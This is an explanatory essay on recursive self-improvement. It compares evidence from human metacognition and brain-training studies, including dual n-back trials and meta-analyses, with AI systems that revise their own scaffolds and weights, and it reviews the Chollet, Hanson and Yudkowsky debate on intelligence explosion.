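# Human metacognitive training and the bottlenecks to recursive self-improvement

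## The question and the terms it needs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. Most people know the idea from discussions of artificial intelligence, where the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a machine cleverer still. The definition also covers people. A person who learns how to study should learn the next subject faster, and could use some of the time saved to find better ways to study. Students, teachers and psychologists have worked on this for more than a century, and many have produced real gains, but none has documented a person whose ability to improve kept growing without limit.

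The reason the human gains stop affects what we should expect from AI. If they stop because brains are slow, forgetful and hard to modify, a machine may be able to keep improving where people could not. But a machine will probably meet the same limits if the gains stop because useful feedback and easy discoveries run out, or because real-world results are slow to arrive.

### What counts as self-improvement

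Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described recursive self-improvement under that name in the early 2000s. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not merely its performance on tasks. Doing a task is object-level work, while changing how one learns or does tasks is meta-level work. If engineers make a chess program stronger every month by feeding it more games, the program is improving at the object level and the engineers are doing all the meta-level work.

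*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing whether a change that a system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement. A system can easily look impressive and still fail this test. An AI agent, as the term is used here, is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, point out that a procedure can produce a series of stronger agents while the procedure itself stays exactly as its designers wrote it, so a better agent is not necessarily better at producing improvements.

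Passing the test does not imply runaway growth either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fade. This broad usage is helpful because it leaves the size and duration of the effect to be measured.

In AI the "self" that improves can be three different things.

One is the model's weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A model might attempt thousands of problems, have a program check its answers, and then train further on the attempts that succeeded. The new ability stays with the model wherever anyone uses it. Training is slow, though, and can damage abilities the model already had.

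Another is the scaffold, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory wrapped around a model whose weights stay fixed. Agents that edit their own code mostly change the scaffold. Edits take effect at once, and people can read and undo them, but the gain disappears whenever the model runs without that scaffold. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction between training-based and training-free learning.

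The third is the research that produces the next model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement in this sense, as AI helping with its own research and development, which leads to better AI systems that help even more. The word "self" is loose here, because the research improves the system's successor, often with human researchers still involved, and may not change the system itself at all.

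*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that a round of improvement takes seconds for the redesign of a scaffold, months for better methods for a model's main training, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. The gains differ too. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) let a small open model improve itself under a fixed budget and tested it on four benchmarks of coding, science and mathematics. Changing only the scaffold raised its average score by 6.6 points, and changing only the weights raised it by 3.9. A system that scheduled both kinds of change, along with the production of new training data, raised it by 10.9. The weight changes were lightweight, so the 3.9-point gain is weak evidence of what full retraining could do.

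### Metacognition

Metacognition, the human version of meta-level work, is monitoring one's own thinking and learning and adjusting them in response. Fleur, Bredeweg and van den Bos (2021), in *Metacognition*, trace its modern study to the psychologist John Flavell's work on what people know about their own memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave it the form that most researchers still use. It has two parts: monitoring, in which the meta level receives information from the object level, and control, in which the meta level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compared these to listening and speaking through a telephone handset.

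A student learning French vocabulary is monitoring when she covers the translations on her cards, tries to recall them, and finds that she is missing about a third. If she then puts aside the cards she knows and spends the rest of the evening on the others, she is using control, which can only be as good as the monitoring behind it. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure of getting everything right. They then recalled 49%, because they had misjudged what they knew and stopped studying too soon.

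Metacognition by itself is not recursive. The student may regulate her learning in the same way for the rest of her life. Recursion would require her to get better at regulating it, and then use that skill to get better still. Nelson and Narens allowed for more than two levels but did not need them to explain memory. Liu and van der Schaar found that existing self-improving AI agents mostly rely on loops that human engineers designed and fixed in advance, so only the bottom level learns.

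### How psychologists measure a gain

Suppose a man practises repeating strings of digits for six weeks and gets much better at it. Whether he also gets better at other tasks is a question of transfer. Near transfer is a gain on tasks closely related to the ones trained, such as repeating strings of letters. Far transfer is a gain on tasks only loosely related to them, such as solving logic puzzles or passing a chemistry course. Becoming a better learner in general would require far transfer.

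To compare results across different tests, researchers convert them into an effect size (g), the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained groups, measured in standard deviations. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a trained group averages 106 and an untrained group 100, g is 6/15, or 0.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would score higher than about 66% of the untrained group.

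The effect size of a training programme means little unless one knows what the comparison group did in the meantime. People who know they are being trained may try harder on the second test, and most people do better the second time anyway. An active control group is a comparison group given some other plausible activity, so that expectation alone cannot explain a difference. Suppose the trained group's IQ scores rise by 6 points, those of a group that does nothing by 1, and those of a group that does crosswords for the same number of hours by 5. The training then has an effect size of 0.33 against the idle group but only 0.07 against the crossword group, even though the trained group's scores are the same in both comparisons.

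### The ratio of successive gains

None of these measures captures compounding. For that one needs the ratio of successive gains (q), the size of one round's improvement divided by the size of the round before. If the first round brings a gain *G* and q stays constant, round *n* brings *G* × q^(*n*−1). When q is below 1 the total can never exceed *G*/(1 − q), however many rounds follow. With a first gain of 10 points:

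| q | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 10 | Total after 3 rounds | Total after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.02 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 100 | none |
| 1.2 | 12 | 51.6 | 36.4 | 259.6 | none |

At q = 0.5, the learner gains half as much each round as in the one before, and the total never passes 20 points. At q = 1, every round adds another 10. At q = 1.2, the total is about 260 after ten rounds, and a fifth of that comes from the last round. The second and third rows lead to very different totals in the long run, but after three rounds they differ by only 3 points, which is within the noise of many tests.

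Some AI experiments now report the numbers needed to calculate q. Tan and colleagues ran six leading models through three rounds in which each model revised its own scaffold, and tested them on command-line tasks. The average gains were 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points, so q was about 0.4 both times. The gains shrank partly because the models started at 80 out of 100 and had little room to improve. But the share of the remaining failures that each round removed also fell, from roughly 37% to 22% to 12%.

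The same researchers also tested whether the improver had got better. They took one system after its first round of improvement and improved it again under the same budget, once with the original improvement procedure and once with a version the system had revised. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one 7.2. The procedure had therefore improved, which makes this recursive self-improvement in the sense defined above. Yet by the fifth round the gains had fallen to 0.7 and 1.4 points, an average q of about 0.5 and 0.6 respectively, so a system can become a better improver and still be heading for a plateau.

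A measured q means little unless every round gets the same effort, because adding researchers or computers can keep progress steady while the return on effort falls. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, therefore defines a system as having recursive gain when the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources.

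*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a quantity closely related to q, a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for infections. It equals χ*a*/σ, where *a* is how much an extra unit of AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that boost that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how much harder the extra unit makes further progress. If *a* is 4%, χ is 50% and σ is 3%, the number is 0.67 and the boost dies away over successive cycles. If the number were above 1, the boost would grow. More money or computing power can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress alone is not evidence of compounding.

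The value of q also depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A player who gains 100 rating points every round has a q of 1 on the rating scale, but the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each round, so the gains grow on the odds scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, and there is often little agreement on which scale is natural. Also, q doesn't measure how quickly the gains come, since a round may last a minute or a school year.

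Human studies rarely measure q. A typical training study tests people, trains some of them for a few weeks, and tests everyone again. Better studies also test them some months later. This shows whether a gain appears, transfers and lasts, but for training in metacognition, Fleur and colleagues found that little was known about transfer or long-term effects. Measuring q would require a second round that gave people who had already learned to study better the same amount of time to improve their methods further as people who had not.

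The usual studies can therefore rule out compounding more easily than they can show it. A gain that has vanished after six months cannot contribute to later gains, and a gain confined to the trained task does not help a person learn anything else. But a lasting gain of 10 points is as consistent with q = 0, where no further gains follow, as with q = 1.2.

### Bottlenecks

When q is below 1, something is holding back the next gain, and the input whose shortage limits that gain is called the bottleneck. We can look for it by adding more of one input at a time and seeing how much each one helps. A student whose essays nobody marks may get little from another ten hours of writing and a lot from one hour with a good teacher, in which case feedback was the bottleneck. Once she has the teacher, more hours of writing may help again. In AI research, Burtsev names human review, experimental capacity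 and secure code execution as inputs that can become scarce as AI systems produce more work.

Another possible bottleneck is the verifier, which is whatever a learner uses to judge whether an answer or a change was good, such as a test suite, a simulator, a judge or real-world results. Tan and colleagues counted 55 working self-improvement loops in 22 fields. In 53 of them, the field's practical work could be checked by running tests, by simulation or by reproducing a known result. Fields such as law and history, where checking means asking an expert, had almost no loops, although models know a good deal about both. This suggests that a lack of ability was not what kept loops out of these fields, but it is only a correlation, and researchers may have started where the work was easiest.

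Whether a bottleneck affects a machine depends on where it comes from. Some bottlenecks come from human biology, such as the need for sleep, and don't apply to computers. Others come from learning itself, since any learner that never finds out which answers were wrong has no basis for correcting them. Still others come from the physical world, such as a chemical reaction that takes three months whether a person or a machine designed the experiment.

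## Arguments from human limits to machine limits

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends on the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual activities would therefore also be better at designing machines, and so would its successors.

People have intelligence and plenty of motive, yet nobody has recursively improved their own intelligence. The shared-limits argument is that any learner, including a machine, would meet the same limits to improvement. The closed-brain argument is that people fail because they cannot inspect or edit their own brains, so their failures are weak evidence about a machine that can edit its own code.

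### The shared-limits argument

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued from human limits to machine limits in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted it at length and answered it in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. Chollet held that a brain only works as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He compared tuning the brain alone to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. Children who grow up in the wild, he wrote, never acquire language even after they return to human society. He added that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing, a language of fewer than 5,000 words and few hard problems to work on.

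Chollet then argued that if the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances and would solve the great open problems. In his view they don't, and none of them can build a mind better than their own. He thought civilisation as a whole might do that over a very long time, and he expected AI to join this slow collective process. He also argued that whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. His main example was science, with physics advancing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

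If that is right, the return on each physicist's effort must have fallen, because the later period had far more physicists. At constant effort, the ratio of successive gains (q) would have been below 1, which makes the case against compounding stronger than it first appears. But there is no agreed scale for progress in physics, so the comparison rests on Chollet's judgement.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) plots the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially. Each further 100 points therefore required multiplying these inputs again. But if strength is measured by the odds of winning, the same straight line is exponential growth. The graph can't settle the dispute unless we know which scale matters for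 producing the next improvement, and we can't learn that from chess because chess programs don't design chess programs.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reached a similar conclusion by considering how innovation works. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness", uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, then uses those advantages to improve the theory, and ends up ruling the world. He found the story silly because we have no reason to expect such a theory. Better health and better jokes, for example, have very little in common. Hanson thought "intelligence" was nearly as loose a word, meaning being good at a great many mental tasks. Making something smarter in general would then require improving many separate capacities, with no general skill of improvement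 to amplify.

Hanson explained the mechanism in a later post on Overcoming Bias, *I Still Don't Get Foom*. ("Foom" is his and Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself very suddenly.) He argued that brains and software both work by combining modules, and that a system that innovates well across many fields would probably need better versions of thousands of them. Notes of a conversation with him, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016), compare these fields to industries. Google's advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry, but not over every other firm in the world.

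Hanson also used a historical case, that of Douglas Engelbart, in his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He then led a skilled team that did this for years, and in 1968 it showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It is hard to think of a more deliberate human attempt at recursive self-improvement, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that too little of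 what the team produced improved its ability to produce more.

One objection to Hanson is that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. This looks like evidence of a single underlying ability that one might be able to raise. Hanson's answer is that tasks share modules. Suppose two tests each depend equally on 100 modules whose quality varies independently. If the tests share 72 of those modules, their scores will correlate at 0.72 even without a general ability.

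Large language models are a bigger problem for his argument. Developers have made single models better at translation, programming and mathematics at the same time by using one training method with more data and computing power. The models may still lack a general skill of improving, but abilities evidently don't have to improve one field at a time.

### The closed-brain argument

Yudkowsky's 2008 posts rely on a distinction between the object level and the meta level. Science builds on itself at the object level, since each discovery makes others possible, but the brains that make the discoveries have stayed much the same since the invention of farming. Yudkowsky called the brain a "protected" level because everything else runs on it and nothing people invent can rewrite it. Writing and the scientific method change how people think, but not deeply. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for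 updating beliefs on evidence, did not make its discoverer think in accordance with it, and no training in rationality could turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein. Most brain-training studies show weak far transfer, as one would expect on this view, but one would also expect it from Hanson's separate modules.

An AI that could rewrite itself down to the machine code would have no protected level, meaning no part that improves the rest but cannot itself be improved. Yudkowsky compared having such a level to spending the interest on a bond, and lacking one to reinvesting it. If the owner of a bond worth 1 spends the interest, paid at a rate *m*, it totals *m* × *t* after time *t*. If the owner reinvests it, the bond's value *y* grows as d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y* and reaches e^(*mt*). At 10% for 50 years, a $100 bond yields $500 of interest in the first case and grows to about $14,800 in the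 second.

He concluded that a self-rewriting AI would almost certainly either peter out or shoot upwards, because steady progress would require each improvement to lead to the next at an exactly balanced rate, a q of 1. This seems too strong, since a process with a q of 0.9 peters out but still produces a total gain ten times its first. The value of q can also change as easy ideas run out or new computers arrive.

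Yudkowsky answered the objection that each step might need exponentially more work by pointing to human evolution. He argued that selection pressure on our ancestors' brains was roughly constant, and that the brains improved at a steady or rising rate. He admitted that this was only an analogy. Evolution also had millions of years and never ran short of generations to test, so the analogy is weak evidence about an AI with a fixed budget.

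Yudkowsky's answer about gifted people is better. A reader commenting on Econlib (2013) put it most simply, saying that clever people have no high-leverage way to change how their brains work. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky added that people vary less than they seem to. Suppose a complex mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand (1/2¹⁰) would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to refine the combination. Complex mental machinery must therefore be nearly universal in the species. Einstein had a slightly better-tuned version of it, not a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. We can't infer the limits of other designs from the cleverest human any more than we could infer the limits of humans from the cleverest chimpanzee.

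Chollet had also argued that no intelligence is truly general, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is much more regular than that average. He gave the example of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance that a coin will land heads as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. The rule starts with no information about the coin, but after a few hundred flips it does about as well as someone who knew from the start that the coin lands heads 73% of the time, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Some learners are therefore more general than others, and a machine might be more general than humans.

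The most striking evidence in the reply is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind. Over many centuries, Go players had built up knowledge that no one could have worked out alone. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after three days of playing against itself, without using any human games. So how long a human culture takes to learn something is no guide to how long a machine will take. But the rules of Go already provide a perfect verifier, and a computer can play out a whole game very quickly. Engineers also wrote the learning procedure, which never changed. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the program was nothing like a self-rewriting AI. It is good evidence that a machine can learn much faster than people where feedback is quick and easy to get, but not that it can improve how it learns.

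### What people have improved together

Chollet and Yudkowsky argued mostly about individual minds, but the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall asked whether human learning as a whole might already be a form of self-improvement. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he defined "universality" as a level of ability at which a learner can go on improving itself without limit. After decades of programs that improved a little and then stopped, many AI researchers thought this was impossible and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

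Individual people do not look universal. They learn quickly in childhood, in set phases, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. Hall also took seriously an argument from inductive bias, the assumptions any learner needs about which patterns are likely. Strong assumptions speed up learning but limit what can be learned, while weak ones make learning too slow to be useful. A lone thinker, even one with unlimited time and memory, might get permanently stuck with the wrong assumptions.

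Hall thought that the scientific community gets around this. Its records remain when members forget or die, and its members start from different assumptions, so sooner or later someone's assumptions will fit the problem. He concluded that science is a working example of unlimited self-improvement, and that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could build an artificial scientific community. The first conclusion goes beyond his evidence, because science may have a ceiling it hasn't reached yet.

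He did not expect a sudden explosion, because he thought the feedback could accelerate only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. That prediction now looks wrong, since programming was one of the first professional skills language models acquired.

Writing, science and schooling are the best evidence that people can improve their own methods and that the gains can build on each other. This counts against the strictest version of the shared-limits argument, which holds that learning by its nature can't compound. Chollet accepted that civilisation improves itself but said the pace is roughly linear. Yudkowsky replied that a glance at world GDP growth refutes this. Hanson, though on the sceptical side, also described history as a series of exponential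 phases, with the world economy now doubling about every 15 years. But GDP growth is not a clean measure of compounding, because the population and the stock of machines were growing too. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that scientific progress had been linear in recent decades, and blamed bureaucracy.

The same history is a problem for the closed-brain argument, because it happened while brains stayed the same. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that if meta-level changes are what speed up history, the great accelerations should follow such changes. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson suspected that industry could not develop until there were networks of specialists, which only a large and dense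 economy could support. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his further claim that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, which wouldn't have needed a very different brain.

People can compound their gains without editing their brains if they have records, tools, other people and a lot of time. But human biology limits how much they can get from all of these. Every child starts from nothing, and Chollet himself noted that education takes longer and researchers' fields get narrower as knowledge grows. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky said that this is a problem for creatures that cannot copy and paste what they know. He also thought that people are bad at combining their abilities. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum with help from four chess masters.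 A single game is weak evidence, but it suggests that adding more people who can communicate only by talking is a poor substitute for a better brain.

The historical record therefore supports a different version of Yudkowsky's 2008 conclusion. If a machine can go further than people, it may be more because it can copy what it has learned and work fast than because it can rewrite its own mind.

### Access without understanding

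Yudkowsky in 2008 had in mind an AI that fully understood its own source code. But the code that runs today's language models is fairly short, and their abilities are in billions of weights that nobody wrote. Developers can read every weight exactly and still not know which ones to change to make the model reason better. A model with access to its own weights starts out with the same problem, somewhat like a person who has a perfect scan of their own brain but knows no neuroscience.

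Hanson warned in the debate that the power to change oneself does not bring the wisdom to do it well. A reader who replied to his betterness post on Overcoming Bias went further, arguing that a system cannot even recognise an improvement, because it has no example of a more intelligent system to compare with. This is an exaggeration, since people can often check an answer they could not have found. Someone who could not have written a program can still see that it fails a test suite, although the difficulty is real where no such test exists.

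Understanding may not be necessary. The human brain evolved through variation and selection, and AI developers can use a similar process much faster. They can change the training data or the learning rule, train a model, score it and try again. If a small training run takes an hour, a laboratory could do about 175,000 of them in sequence during the twenty years it takes to raise a person, and many more in parallel. It can also start each run from the same point, which no parent or teacher can do with a child.

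Trial and error gets around the lack of understanding, but it uses more computing power and relies more heavily on the verifier. Training one of the largest models takes months, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. A bad test will also select bad changes, however quickly the developers run it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a disagreement over whether AI systems could speed up progress through better algorithms alone, or whether progress would stall because new algorithms become harder to find or need more computing power to test.

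### Five differences to test

The closed-brain argument depends on specific differences between human and machine learners. Each difference leads to a prediction that experiments can test.

People can change their habits but not the way their memory works, whereas machines or their developers can change anything in the code or the weights. If this difference matters, a system that revises its own improvement procedure should improve more than one with a fixed procedure and the same budget, and its lead should grow with each round. A lead that stayed constant after it first appeared would mean that revising the procedure brings only a one-off gain.

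Each new physicist takes some twenty years to educate, but a developer can duplicate a trained model, with everything it has learned, in minutes. An improvement in one copy should therefore reach all the others with almost no extra effort. But copies also have the same blind spots, and in Hall's account the scientific community worked because its members had different ones. If he was right, the benefit of adding more copies should diminish sooner when they are identical than when they are varied.

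A student who spends a year on a bad method cannot get the year back, but a developer can restore an earlier version of a model. Machines should therefore be able to try risky changes without the damage building up, provided someone notices the damage. If self-modifying systems get steadily worse while their test scores rise, the ability to reset has not helped them.

**Speed.** Hall estimated that, ten years after the first human-level AI, faster hardware alone would let the same software work 1,000 times as fast as a person at the original cost, enough to take a college course, homework included, in ten minutes. Yudkowsky guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold might make progress only 50 times faster, because their experiments would still take time. The advantage of speed should therefore be largest in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can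 check the work, and smallest in fields that depend on laboratory experiments or studies of patients.

**Added hardware.** People can't enlarge their own brains, but a machine can use more computers. Yudkowsky compared adding hardware to enlarging a pile of uranium, where the same reaction dies out in a small pile but grows in a large enough one. He conceded that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI only ten times faster at improving itself. His comparison holds only if extra hardware raises q as well as making each gain bigger.

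## Brain training and the attempt to raise general ability

In brain training, a person practises a basic mental ability, such as memory or attention, in the hope of getting better at everything else they do. Most people who want to learn faster work on a subject or a study method instead. If brain training worked, it would be a good candidate for recursive self-improvement, because people could use their better memories to find better ways of training memory.

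### Transfer through shared elements

Many nineteenth-century teachers defended Latin and geometry by arguing that they strengthened the mind in general. The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this idea in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* by training people on one task and measuring their performance on others before and after. In one experiment, people practised marking every printed word that contained both an *e* and an *s* until they were much faster, then went back to marking other kinds of words. In another, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. All but one person improved more on shapes like the ones they had practised than on different shapes.

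Within the practised task, skill was uneven even between areas of nearly the same size. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres but only 3.1 for areas of 42. Jumps like this were too common across the people tested to be due to chance.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only where the two have elements in common. For example, someone who has learned what a rectangle of 49 square centimetres looks like can judge that a triangle is about as big, and someone who has noticed that they usually guess too low can correct for it with any shape. Under this theory, brain training could still work if one element were part of nearly every mental task, because improving that element would help with nearly all of them.

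They also admitted that they had measured only how well people did on the other tasks after training, not how fast people could then learn them. They could have missed a benefit if training left people no better at a new task at first but quicker to learn it. Modern brain-training studies nearly always have the same gap.

### Training working memory

Working memory looked like the element that brain trainers needed. It is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while working with it, as when adding 47 and 38 without paper. People with more of it tend to be better at reading comprehension and to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

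The best-known exercise is the dual n-back. Every three seconds a computer speaks a letter and shows a square in one of eight positions around the edge of the screen. The player presses one key if the letter matches the one *n* steps earlier, and another if the square's position does. When *n* is 2, a player who hears H, Q, H should press the letter key at the second H. When *n* is 3, the player has to remember the last three letters and positions in order, and drop the oldest pair whenever a new one arrives. After each block of 20 + *n* steps, the program adjusts the difficulty to keep the player near their limit. It raises *n* by 1 if the player made at most two errors with the letters and at most two with the squares, lowers it by 1 after more than five errors, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

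In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that this exercise raised fluid intelligence in adults. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes four groups that trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, about 25 minutes a day, each with a comparison group that did not train. Everyone took a test that involved choosing the missing piece of a grid of patterns. The trained groups improved more than the comparison groups, and longer training brought larger gains. Until then, there had been no evidence that adults could raise such scores except by practising the tests themselves.

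But the comparison groups had done nothing, so the gain might have come from motivation or any demanding activity. Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013), in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, repeated the experiment with more training and better controls. They paired young adults by age, gender and score on a pattern test, then chose at random which member of each pair would do 20 sessions of dual n-back. The other spent 20 sessions tracking four moving dots among 12 identical ones. The tracking also got harder as people improved, so it was itself a plausible form of brain training. A third group did no training.

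Both training groups improved greatly at the task they practised. The n-back group went from an average *n* of 3.2 to 5.1, and the trackers could follow dots moving about 70% faster. On the pattern test, scored out of 17, the n-back group went from 13.3 to 13.2, the trackers from 13.6 to 13.3 and the idle group from 13.3 to 12.7. The n-back group also had no reliable advantage in vocabulary, reading or processing speed. Nor was there reliable evidence of near transfer. On two other tests of working memory, in which people remember letters while checking sums or sentences, the n-back group's combined score rose by 15 points and the idle group's by 10, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each group had only about 20 people, so the study could have missed a small effect.

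Ten participants in the n-back group returned about six months later and had kept roughly four-fifths of their gain on the task, so forgetting was not the problem.

Before training, people's n-back scores correlated at 0.50 with their scores on the pattern test, which was one of the main reasons to expect transfer. But raising their n-back scores did not raise their pattern test scores. Two scores can be correlated even if improving one does not improve the other.

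Some of Thompson's participants said their strategy was to picture each spoken letter inside the square on the screen. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, describe two studies in which researchers simply taught people a visualisation strategy. It improved their performance on the n-back and on some measures in new versions of it, but not on working-memory tasks with a different structure, as the shared-elements account would predict. Strategy can't fully explain the improvement, however, since Thompson's participants kept improving long after they had settled on one.

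Other controlled trials have mostly had similar results. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) compared five weeks of dual n-back with training in processing speed among 57 people aged 30 to 60, and found no gain in working memory, speed or fluid intelligence. *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence* (Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues) tested training in remembering items while doing something else. The training improved performance on similar tasks that used different materials, but the gains did not extend beyond those tasks.

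The choice of control group matters because people's expectations can change their scores. Masurovsky (2020), in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, describes an experiment in which researchers recruited people with two advertisements. One promised "Brain Training & Cognitive Enhancement", and the other just invited people to take part in a study. Both groups did equally well at the training, but the people who had answered the first advertisement scored higher on the cognitive tests afterwards. They also believed more strongly that people can change their intelligence. The same researchers checked 19 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that 17 had recruited in the first way.

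### The combined evidence

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the larger ones. Gobet and Sala report a second-order meta-analysis, which does the same with the results of other meta-analyses. It combined 14 meta-analyses, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The programmes studied were working-memory training, video games, music lessons, chess and exergames (video games that involve physical exercise).

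The average far transfer was g = 0.12, or just under 2 points on an IQ scale. When the researchers kept only studies with active control groups, and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the average fell to 0.00. The same thing happened with each kind of training:

| Training | Who trained | All control groups, uncorrected (g) | Active control groups, corrected (g) |
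|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Working memory | Typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games | Adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music | Typically developing children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess | Typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exergames | Older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The chess figure in the last column comes from only three samples. Near transfer remained after the same checks, and its size varied with the age of the people trained.

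The average effect could be zero even if some programmes work. For example, if half the programmes had a g of 0.2 and the other half −0.2, the average would be zero, but anyone could benefit by choosing a programme from the first half. To find out whether programmes differ in their effects, one has to check whether their results vary more than they would by chance.

Chance alone can make studies of the same effect disagree widely. Gobet and Sala borrow an example from a textbook on meta-analysis, in which a computer simulated 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. Each study had about 40 imaginary participants, and the true correlation was always 0.33. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. Nineteen were significant and 11 were not, and the link seemed stronger in large organisations than in small ones. Someone who didn't know the data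 were simulated could easily build a theory to explain these differences.

The different kinds of brain training seem to produce much the same results. The second-order analysis had ten separate averages for far transfer, and before correction their variance was 0.0013. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.0024, so there was no sign of real differences between the kinds of training. After correction, the averages varied far less than chance predicts. The correction may have pulled them together, so the uncorrected comparison is more convincing. Some true variation remained among the studies of music and of action video games, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so some particular version of these could still have a small benefit.

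The lack of variation matters as much as the average effect of zero, because it rules out the usual remedy for a disappointing average, which is to try many versions and keep the best. That remedy works only if some versions really are better than others. Suppose a company tests 100 useless programmes, each on 20 people who train and 20 who don't. By luck alone, the best of the 100 will appear to have a g of about 0.8, and in a second trial its g will fall back towards zero.

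Gobet and Sala conclude that the absence of far transfer is a constant of human cognition, and that researchers should stop looking for such transfer. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker, because it covers only programmes that people have tried, most of which were short.

### The case for brain training

Gobet and Sala were partly answering a 2019 article by Green and 47 other researchers in the field, who objected to the category of "brain training". Green and colleagues argued that every programme is different and so will have its own pattern of effects, and that inconsistent methods make the existing studies hard to compare. They wanted larger and longer trials, and more funding for them. Gobet and Sala replied that researchers should measure whether programmes differ in their effects rather than assume it, and that the measurements show almost no true differences in far transfer.

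A second dispute is about control groups. In 2020 Au and colleagues combined many earlier results and found no meaningful difference between active and passive control groups. If they are right, there is less reason to discard the 0.12. Gobet and Sala replied that Au's analysis counted some studies more than once, left out everything published after 2016, and mixed near transfer, where placebo effects hardly show up, with far transfer.

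Gobet and Sala also pointed out that researchers often call a control group active when it has very little to do. A laboratory in Padua reported medium to large gains, including far transfer, in nearly all of more than ten studies of older adults, but its control groups often only filled in questionnaires about their lives. When another team compared the same training with a demanding visual-search exercise, it found a little near transfer and no far transfer. Gobet and Sala conducted many of the meta-analyses they rely on, so they are not neutral, but this example supports their point.

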